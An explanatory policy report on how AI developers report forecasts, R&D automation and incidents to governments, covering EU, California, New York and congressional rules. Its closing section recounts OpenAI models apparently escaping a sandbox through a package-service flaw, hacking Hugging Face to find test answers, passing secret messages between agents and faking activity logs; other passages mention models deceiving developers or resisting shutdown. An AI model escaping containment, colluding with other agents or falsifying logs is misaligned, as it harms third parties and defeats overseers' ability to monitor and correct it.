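# Confidential reporting of forecasts and incidents by AI developers to governments

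## What governments want to know and why developers hold back

Under confidential reporting, AI developers tell a government body, but not the public, about the systems they are building and what has gone wrong with them. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Governments cannot observe from outside how well these companies' unreleased models perform, how much of the companies' own research those models now carry out, or what the companies expect their next models to do. California, New York and the European Union have adopted laws or codes that call for some of this information, and bills before the US Congress would call for more. These measures help governments little unless the reports are candid, and developers often have good reasons to withhold information.

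### The case for reporting

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues made the general case for reporting in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), before California or New York had legislated. They argued that reports from developers would alert people in government and industry to new risks, push less careful developers toward better practice, and keep regulators informed about a technology that had often caught them off guard. They noted that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models. Public records were not enough. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but they covered only tangible harm from systems already in use and left out near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

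Kolt and colleagues also wanted developers to report incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards to government, other developers and outside experts, but to tell only government about upcoming training runs and the tasks they expected their models to perform. The US government had begun privately gathering information about frontier development in January 2024, under the Defense Production Act. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the government proposed a rule that September to make the reporting permanent but never finalised it.

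### Past, present and future

An incident report describes a past event in which an AI system caused harm, escaped its limits or fell under an intruder's control. In July 2026, for example, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the company Hugging Face. Such events usually leave logs, and sometimes victims, so an investigator can check the developer's account.

Governments also want measures of present activity. Much of the interest lies in AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Anthropic, for example, has reported that in March 2026 AI carried out 1% of the company's R&D work on its own, with people supervising only in broad terms, and that by August the share had reached 26%. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen measures and pick out four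 as promising candidates for confidential reporting to government, possibly as industry-wide aggregates:

- how far AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research process
- how a company divides its computing power between activities
- what share of its R&D spending goes on computing

Accounts and usage records can confirm or contradict most such figures, once somebody has settled the definitions.

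A development forecast is a developer's estimate of what its future models will be able to do, and when. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for one such estimate. An inspector cannot check a forecast against outcomes when a company files it, and a forecast that later proves wrong may still have been honest. To judge whether it was honest, the inspector has to find out what the company's managers believed at the time of filing.

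### Why governments want forecasts

Governments want early notice mainly because they need time to prepare. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, points out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. A long training run takes three months or somewhat more, and a company can put an improved model to work on its own research almost at once. In the paper's example from biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. A government that first learns of a dangerous capability on release day starts preparing when it should already have finished. Mulani and Whittlestone had earlier made a similar case for giving the British government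 advance knowledge of AI developments, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*.

Governments also want to know about internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. If the strongest models are used internally for months before release, public information lags behind what governments need to track. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that only direct evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development.

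An investigation at Anthropic later in the year gave some idea of the size of this blind spot. In August, according to IFP, independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI progress. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. On Anthropic's own benchmark index the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The system card of a public model, Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's explanation that its own figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the margin of error, so it means little. It matters more that Anthropic's own data clearly showed acceleration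 while an outside index showed none.

Outsiders can forecast some things well. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025 and found that the median was close to the actual result on several technical benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median prediction was 40% and the result was 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. A government therefore needs a developer's help less to predict benchmark scores than to judge what the models will do in the world.

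### Public predictions and private beliefs

Confidential forecasts could give officials the probabilities that AI company leaders leave out of their public predictions. IFP summarises statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic as estimates of full AI R&D automation by 2028, but neither leader said how likely that was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a goal in October 2025, saying the company aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. In November 2026 OpenAI was still describing strong progress toward that date, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the company "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next.

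Developers' public predictions also reach investors, recruits and rivals, so they may not match what managers tell each other. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's findings appeared, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

More exact forecasts exist in private. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which METR lists "forecasts of a future model's metrics" among the material that Anthropic had shared. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give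 others a roadmap for going faster.

None of this shows that Anthropic believes one thing and tells the public another. thezvi argues nearly the opposite, that insiders have been loudly announcing what their private data imply and outsiders, including METR's own team, did not believe them. That may be right about the general direction. But the public statements don't give the date and range that an official needs to decide how much vaccine capacity to pay for, and by when.

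### What candour means

A candid report states what the reporter believes, on time and without leaving out what matters. Candour can fail through silence, delay or shading.

A company is silent when it files nothing, and also when it files a report that omits the awkward part. Kolt and colleagues warned that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, which would leave them with less to report. Delay is a failure even if the report is accurate. If a warning about a model reaches the government after the company's staff have used the model for three months, the government has lost three months of preparation. Shading means adjusting an estimate or choosing words so that the reader believes something the writer does not. Forecasters in other industries have shaded their figures when money or regulation depended on them.

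Developers can also make errors without shading their reports. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the case on automated R&D did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic may well have believed the conclusion. If so, the report was candid but poorly supported, and better methods would fix it. Better methods would not prevent shading, because a developer that shades a report already knows it is misleading.

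### What a developer stands to lose

The most obvious danger for a company is that its own report becomes evidence against it. A regulator may use the report to impose a penalty, and a claimant may use it in a lawsuit.

A report can also alarm officials about conduct that breaks no rule, and lead to new rules or direct intervention. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) acknowledges that a developer could attract scrutiny by admitting that it runs its models with little human oversight, and that even a private report could trouble the regulator. In June 2026 the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, and it worked with the company on security before they became available again (Fortune, 2026). Whatever prompted that decision, other developers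 will have noticed that an alarmed government can block access to their models.

Developers also want to protect their secrets. Figures on how a company allocates its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or the existence of a new training run well before the model's release. IFP, which generally prefers public disclosure, considers such concerns manageable because the leading developers probably know most of the industry-level facts already. That argument is weaker for a forecast about one company's next model, which rivals do not know. Developers also fear embarrassment and being the only company to admit to problems. Kolt and colleagues listed the lack of any assurance that competitors would report as a separate obstacle.

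Outsiders can overestimate these motives. Some of the forecasters in Epoch AI's review expected developers to hide high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, for fear of scrutiny. The median forecast was 62%, but the published result reached 82%. However, high scores help sell models, unlike reports of containment failures. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers benefit from finding troubling practices early because they can fix them before the problems grow. While this is a reason to look for problems, it is less clear that developers also benefit from telling the government about them.

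### An illustrative comparison of costs

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that reporting a matter to the government gives a company a 20% chance of losing $50 million, for an expected cost of $10 million. Concealing it carries a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, for an expected cost of $100,000. A company that considers only these expected costs will conceal the matter.

A legal protection that cuts the probability of the $50 million loss from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers the expected cost of reporting from $10 million to $1 million, but concealment still costs a tenth as much. Reporting costs less than concealment only when the probability of loss times its size is smaller than the probability of detection times the penalty. The table shows what happens when other terms change.

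| Illustrative case | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $10 million | $0.1 million |
| Protection only | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| Protection, with certain detection | $1 million | $1 million |
| Protection, with a $20 million fine | $1 million | $2 million |
| Protection, with detection at 0.5 and a $4 million fine | $1 million | $2 million |
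| Protection, with the $50 million loss added to the fine on detection | $1 million | $5.1 million |
| No protection, with the $50 million loss added to the fine on detection | $10 million | $5.1 million |

With a fine of $1 million, concealing costs as much as reporting only if detection is certain. Protection alone could make reporting cheaper if it pushed the probability of loss below 0.002, a hundredth of its starting value, but that would be hard for any statute to achieve. In the last two rows, a company that conceals and gets caught bears the original loss as well as the fine. Reporting is then cheaper with protection, but without it the company still does better to conceal.

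Rewards can also help. In the protected case, any benefit of reporting worth more than $0.9 million would be enough. Kolt and colleagues suggested two rewards. Developers who contribute their own safety information could get access to other developers' information, and a developer could pay a bond in advance and recover it in stages while it takes part in good faith.

An investigator may find the logs of a hidden incident, but it is harder to prove that a company did not believe its own forecast. If the chance of proving it is 0.01, the fine has to exceed $100 million before it outweighs even the $1 million cost of reporting with protections. Governments that want candid forecasts therefore have to rely mainly on reducing what developers lose by sharing them. Developers do share sensitive material when the recipient cannot punish them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*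 drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR has no power to fine anyone. Those companies volunteered, though, so their behaviour may not show how a developer would act under a legal duty.

Lawmakers can lower the cost of a candid report with five protections:

- An independent recipient: the developer reports to a body that does not enforce the rules.
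- Confidentiality: the law bars the recipient from passing the report to the public, rivals or other outsiders.
- De-identification: the recipient removes details that would show who made the report or whom it concerns.
- Immunity: the reporter escapes a penalty for the conduct it reports.
- Use limits: the law restricts what government or courts may do with the report, whatever the reporter's liability for the conduct itself.

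## The forecasts developers are asked to give

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the clearest request for a development forecast now in force. Elsewhere, governments and campaigners have mostly asked for plans and measurements, such as the size of the next training run or the extent of AI R&D automation, that officials could use to make their own forecasts.

### A date for the next risk tier

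The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to write a safety framework that includes "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above "the highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their existing models" (Measure 1.1(2)(c)). A signatory may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its reasoning, assumptions and uncertainties.

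The estimate concerns when a company will "have" such a model, not when it will release one. On the plain wording, this covers internal deployment, so a developer that expects to cross a tier with a model only its own staff use should give the date of that crossing.

Signatories must approve the framework at least two weeks before they put a model on the market, and send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it. They then review it every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. An estimate could be almost a year old when an official reads it, although a long training run takes only about three months. The code tells signatories to keep the framework up to date, and gives the likelihood that a model will gain materially different capabilities as one example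 of a reason for early review. That might cover a sharp change in a forecast, but probably not a gradual one.

### How companies set the tiers

A risk tier is a level of danger that a company defines in advance, mainly by what a model can do. Measure 4.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached. Every signatory must set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory therefore has to give at least four estimates.

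METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, gives examples of tiers. A model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to check the identity of users who want its advanced hacking abilities and monitor for criminal use. A model reaches the AI R&D tier if it can complete, half the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or if it more than doubles the speed of machine-learning researchers.

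The code leaves these definitions to the companies, and the definitions strongly affect the dates. Suppose a developer's best model can handle eight-hour hacking tasks, and the developer expects that length to double every four months. If it sets the next tier at 40 hours, it needs about 2.3 doublings and should forecast reaching it in about nine months. If it sets the tier at 400 hours, it needs about 5.6 doublings and should forecast reaching it in nearly two years. Both tiers are measurable and unreached, and the developer's beliefs about its technology are the same in each case. An official who compares two companies' dates without comparing their tiers could easily conclude wrongly that one company is far ahead.

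A company also has a reason to prefer the later date. Its framework has to describe the safeguards needed at each tier. Under Measure 4.2, if it can foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable, it has to act before it proceeds, for instance by adding safeguards or holding the model back. A developer that forecasts reaching a higher tier within six months invites the AI Office to ask whether those safeguards are ready, and it can put that question off by forecasting two years instead.

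The AI Office can now formally ask developers such questions. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. The requests on safety covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. A company that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine.

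Under one of the code's recitals, the AI Office will treat what companies tell it about future developments as "subject to change". A company can therefore revise an estimate without appearing to have broken a promise, but it would be hard to use the recital to excuse an estimate the company never believed.

### The six-month outlook

Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model they put on the market. Under Measure 7.3(4), the report must outline the techniques and assets, including other AI systems, that the company intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The company must also say how future versions and more advanced models may differ from its current ones in capabilities and tendencies, and what new safeguards it plans.

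For its most capable models on the market, a signatory normally updates the report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, or if it will release a more capable one within a month. The outlook is therefore more current than the timeline in the framework, but much less specific, since the company need not attach a date or a probability to any capability. The outlook can also arrive after the model's release, because a company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version, which need not contain the outlook.

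Other parts of the report would help the AI Office make its own forecasts. The company has to describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which is directly relevant to AI R&D automation. It also has to report changes that affect the wider risk landscape. The code's examples include newly found scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the data or computing power behind it, and new designs that make much better use of computing power. An analyst with this material from several companies might produce a better industry forecast than any one company could.

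The AI Office may not have had such an analyst. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who had drafted the chapter warned that nobody at the office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the office. They recommended creating a technical foresight unit and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff. A company has little reason to prepare an estimate carefully if nobody receiving it can question the assumptions behind it.

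### Pooling the developers' answers

The AI Office chairs a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the code. On 27 March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, presented an idea for producing forecasts jointly. Developers would answer forecasting questions separately twice a year, and their answers would go into an anonymous pool.

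This could solve some of the problems with the timelines in company frameworks. If every developer answered the same questions, officials would no longer have to compare dates for different tiers. Two rounds a year would also halve the longest gap between forecasts. And a developer might be more willing to give an early date if nobody could trace it to them, although with so few companies in the pool, it may still be possible to guess who gave which answer.

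An aggregate forecast can conceal the chance that at least one developer will cross a threshold, which is what a government most needs to know. Suppose that five developers each see a 20% chance of crossing some threshold within six months. The average forecast is 20%, but if the five outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one developer would cross the threshold would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The outcomes are linked, because developers use similar methods and chips, so the actual chance is between 20% and 67%. The organisers would need to ask separately when the first developer will cross the threshold, or publish enough of the spread of forecasts for officials to estimate that date.

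Signatories at the meeting had questions about compliance, and Measure 1.1(2)(c) resolves only some of the questions that a pooled exercise raises. A company may take account of forecasts it has produced with other providers, so it can cite the pooled forecast. But the estimate in its framework must cover its own models and tiers, which an industry-wide figure does not. The measure also leaves unclear whether a company whose private estimate is much earlier than the pooled one must explain the difference. If companies can simply adopt the pooled figure, the exercise could make their individual estimates less candid.

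CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes sessions at the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026 about monitoring models after release, copyright and "marginal-risk" clauses, and reports no decision on pooled forecasts. A marginal-risk clause lets a developer consider going ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office wants such clauses confined to exceptional circumstances and, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, subject to strict rules on evidence and procedure. A developer with such a clause may speed up in response to a rival, so it cannot predict its own timetable without predicting the rival's. This is an argument for some kind of joint forecasting exercise.

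### What companies have published

A company could be as specific as METR's template, which has blanks for the dates at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each risk, followed by spaces for the justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. The 10th percentile is the date by which the company thinks it has a one in ten chance of crossing the tier. A health ministry might have to prepare for that date even if the company thinks a much later one is more likely. A bare range such as "one to three years" also fits the code's wording, but the ministry could not tell from it how likely the company thinks an earlier crossing is. METR kept the section on timelines when it revised the template in November 2025.

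Public company documents are less precise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to cover the EU code and California's law, has sections on tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. None of its headings is about timelines, so any estimate would have to appear under another heading or in the copy that the AI Office receives. Anthropic published a compliance framework in response to the California law, which requires developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company can meet that requirement in full without predicting when its models will become more dangerous.

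The vagueness extends well beyond forecasts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but it also finds the commitments too vague for outsiders to hold companies to them.

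Public versions of the frameworks may understate what companies tell the AI Office. The code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risks. It also lets them remove sensitive commercial information, and a timeline for an unreleased model is an obvious thing to remove. Weak public frameworks are therefore poor evidence that the confidential estimates are weak, but outsiders cannot tell whether those estimates are good.

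### The American rule on planned training runs

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. They had to tell the government about ongoing and planned training, the security around it, who held the finished models and how the models had performed in safety tests.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make this reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would have told the bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations or planned to begin one within six months. It would also have reported any computing cluster it had or planned to acquire that exceeded a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second and a minimum network speed. The bureau would then have sent questions,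 and the company would have had 30 days to answer them.

The thresholds for clusters and training runs would have worked well together. A cluster at its threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. At a more realistic 40% of the maximum, it would need about 29 days. Officials who received a report of a planned cluster would therefore have known that the company would soon be able to carry out a reportable training run in about a month, even if it had not yet planned one.

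Under this rule, companies would have had to report their plans but not predict what the resulting models could do. Such reports are easier to check, because an inspector can compare a planned training run with chip orders, electricity contracts and, six months later, what the company did. But the government is left to predict the models' capabilities, which is the hardest part of the forecast. Computing power is a poor guide to capability when research methods are improving quickly, and a company that has automated much of its research could make large gains without a larger training run.

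President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule.

### Proposals in Britain and the United States

Mulani and Whittlestone's 2023 proposal for Britain, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), was also about giving officials information, in this case about developers' foundation models.

In its March 2025 recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic proposed classified and unclassified channels for AI laboratories and intelligence agencies to share intelligence about threats. The proposal would not have required developers to file forecasts through these channels. In the public text of the same submission, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI systems to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Developers could also use a classified channel to share the probabilities and evidence behind such a forecast,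 but only if someone asked for them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, proposed in an August 2026 blueprint that developers make quarterly filings and send updates on AI R&D automation within four business days. They would receive no immunity in return. American listed companies already follow a similar timetable, reporting their finances every quarter and disclosing most major events within four business days.

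The short deadline addresses delay more than shading. The jump in Anthropic's automated share of R&D, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, shows why delay matters. Quarterly filings would have covered the start of this rise in March and one later point in June. Without an update in between, officials would not have learned the August figure until the filing after September. A four-day rule would help only if it clearly defined a reportable change. Otherwise, a company could describe each month's increase as too small to report.

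### Who makes the prediction

The channels that have a timetable differ in how much of the forecasting they leave to government.

| Channel | Timing | What the developer supplies | Who makes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU safety framework | Review at least once a year | Estimated dates for exceeding the current risk tier | The developer |
| EU model report | At release, then normally every six months | Plans and expected changes in capability | The developer, but with no required dates or probabilities |
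| Pooled exercise presented to the EU taskforce | Twice a year | Separate answers for an anonymous pool | The developers together |
| US rule proposed in 2024 | Quarterly | Large training runs and clusters, current or planned | The government |
| ARI's proposed filings | Quarterly, with updates in four business days | Information on AI R&D automation | The government, from the reported trend |

Measurements are easier to verify, but they are not forecasts by themselves. For example, if the automated share in Anthropic's two figures keeps rising by five percentage points a month, as it did on average between March and August, it will reach 90% about thirteen months after August. If it instead follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points, it will reach 90% in under five months. More frequent figures would help an official choose between these projections, but the company's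 researchers may already know which tasks AI still fails at and whether the next model is likely to manage them. To learn what they know, a government has to ask the company for its forecast as well as its figures.

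## Incident reports and summaries of internal risk

Laws on reporting past events and present risks are further along than laws on reporting forecasts. California already requires such reports, New York and Illinois will require them from 1 January 2027, and the EU's code of practice covers them. Two bills in Congress would create a federal duty to report, and one would require developers to report some of a model's abilities before the model has harmed anyone.

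### The state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these companies must report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services:

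- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if death or injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

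A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The deception trigger is therefore the only one that can apply when a model has caused no serious harm.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no fine under the act if they don't.

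The report can be brief, but it has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts for a much longer list of what a report on a compromised AI agent should contain, including the agent's memory, level of autonomy, tools used, message history and execution logs. An official with only a short statement could count incidents but would struggle to work out why one happened.

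New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days in California's SB 53. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the final version of the act brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a wiki entry, lists essentially the same four reporting triggers as SB 53. Illinois modelled its law on the other two, with the same deadline and fines as New York, according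 to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*.

The findings in SB 53 state that timely reports will help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains similar language. But discovering a new capability is not one of the four triggers for an incident report, so a developer that learns its new model can help design a pathogen has no incident to report until one of those triggers occurs.

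### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Commitment 9 of the code of practice sets deadlines that depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

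Unlike the state laws, these rules require companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, and they tie the maximum fine to company revenue. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

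A separate article of the AI Act covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Pustozerova and colleagues note.

### Two bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is Representative Jay Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its July text uses California's four reporting triggers but drops the condition that someone must die or be injured, so developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights. They would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly report with anonymised totals.

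The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a longer deadline of seven days but a much wider set of triggers, including a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers the bill covers and could add further triggers. Developers could file before they had all the facts and send supplements later, so they would have less excuse for waiting until an internal investigation was over.

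| Rule | Status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Death or injury from compromised weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
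| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Disrupted infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Any unauthorised access to weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | $1 million per violation per day |
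| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Attempts to escape control; theft of weights; dangerous cyber, weapons or AI-research capabilities; some near misses | 7 days, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of serious harm | $2 million per violation per day |

Daily fines could make concealing an incident more expensive than reporting it. In the earlier hypothetical example, reporting without legal protection had an expected cost of $10 million, and a developer that concealed an incident had a 10% chance of getting caught. If the developer hid the incident for 90 days, the maximum fine would be $1 million in California, $90 million under the FRONTIER Act and $180 million under the AI Incident Reporting Act. Given the 10% chance of getting caught, the expected cost of concealment would be $0.1 million, $9 million and $18 million, respectively. Only the last figure exceeds the expected cost of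 reporting, and it assumes the government imposes the maximum fine. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also lower the cost of reporting by limiting what government and courts may do with a report.

### Reporting a capability

One clause of the AI Incident Reporting Act would require a developer to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The clause applies if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. It mentions progress that could "significantly compress timelines" for more capable systems. Of the incident rules in the table, this clause comes closest to requiring a forecast, since the developer would report a current capability because of what it implies about later models.

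The "unprompted" clause would be difficult to apply. AI systems at these companies mostly do research that people assign to them. If "unprompted" excludes all assigned work, the clause covers very little. If it means only that nobody told the model to speed up research in general, the clause could cover much of what Anthropic's models were doing in August 2026, when AI carried out 26% of the company's R&D under broad supervision. The clause also has no numerical threshold, so it could have the same problem as ARI's four-day rule, in that no single month's increase may look large enough to report.

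The condition about the developer's beliefs also makes violations harder to prove. An inspector can check from usage records whether a model did the research, but to show that the company should have reported it, the inspector must also establish that the company knew, or had good reason to believe, that the consequences could be serious. A company that never asks its staff to assess those consequences leaves less evidence of this.

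The bill's near-miss clause is also narrow. It covers cases where serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, or somebody outside the company, prevented it. If the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm, the clause does not apply, although another trigger might. For example, if a model helps a user plan an attack and the plan fails because the user loses interest, the developer must report it. If the developer's monitoring system blocks the user just before the attack, the developer does not have to report it under this clause, even though other developers might learn a lot from how close the user came. The distinction spares companies from reporting every routine block, but it also gives them a reason to credit their own safeguards when the cause is unclear.

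### The attack on Hugging Face

The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 is a good test of these rules because it was serious and public but injured no one. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to its account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages.

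The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently because it might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It stopped the intrusion by itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

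METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, later investigated. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, which weakens the assumption that an investigator can check a developer's account of an incident against the logs. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, but it limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

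Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's law. The attack caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so only the deception trigger could apply, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED.

That last point is debatable. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. Faking logs also looks like a way to defeat the developer's monitoring. The state would still have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. But Snow spoke before the investigators published their report in late August. New York's law would probably have led to the same dispute if it had been in force, and its shorter deadline would not have applied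 to an event that did not trigger reporting.

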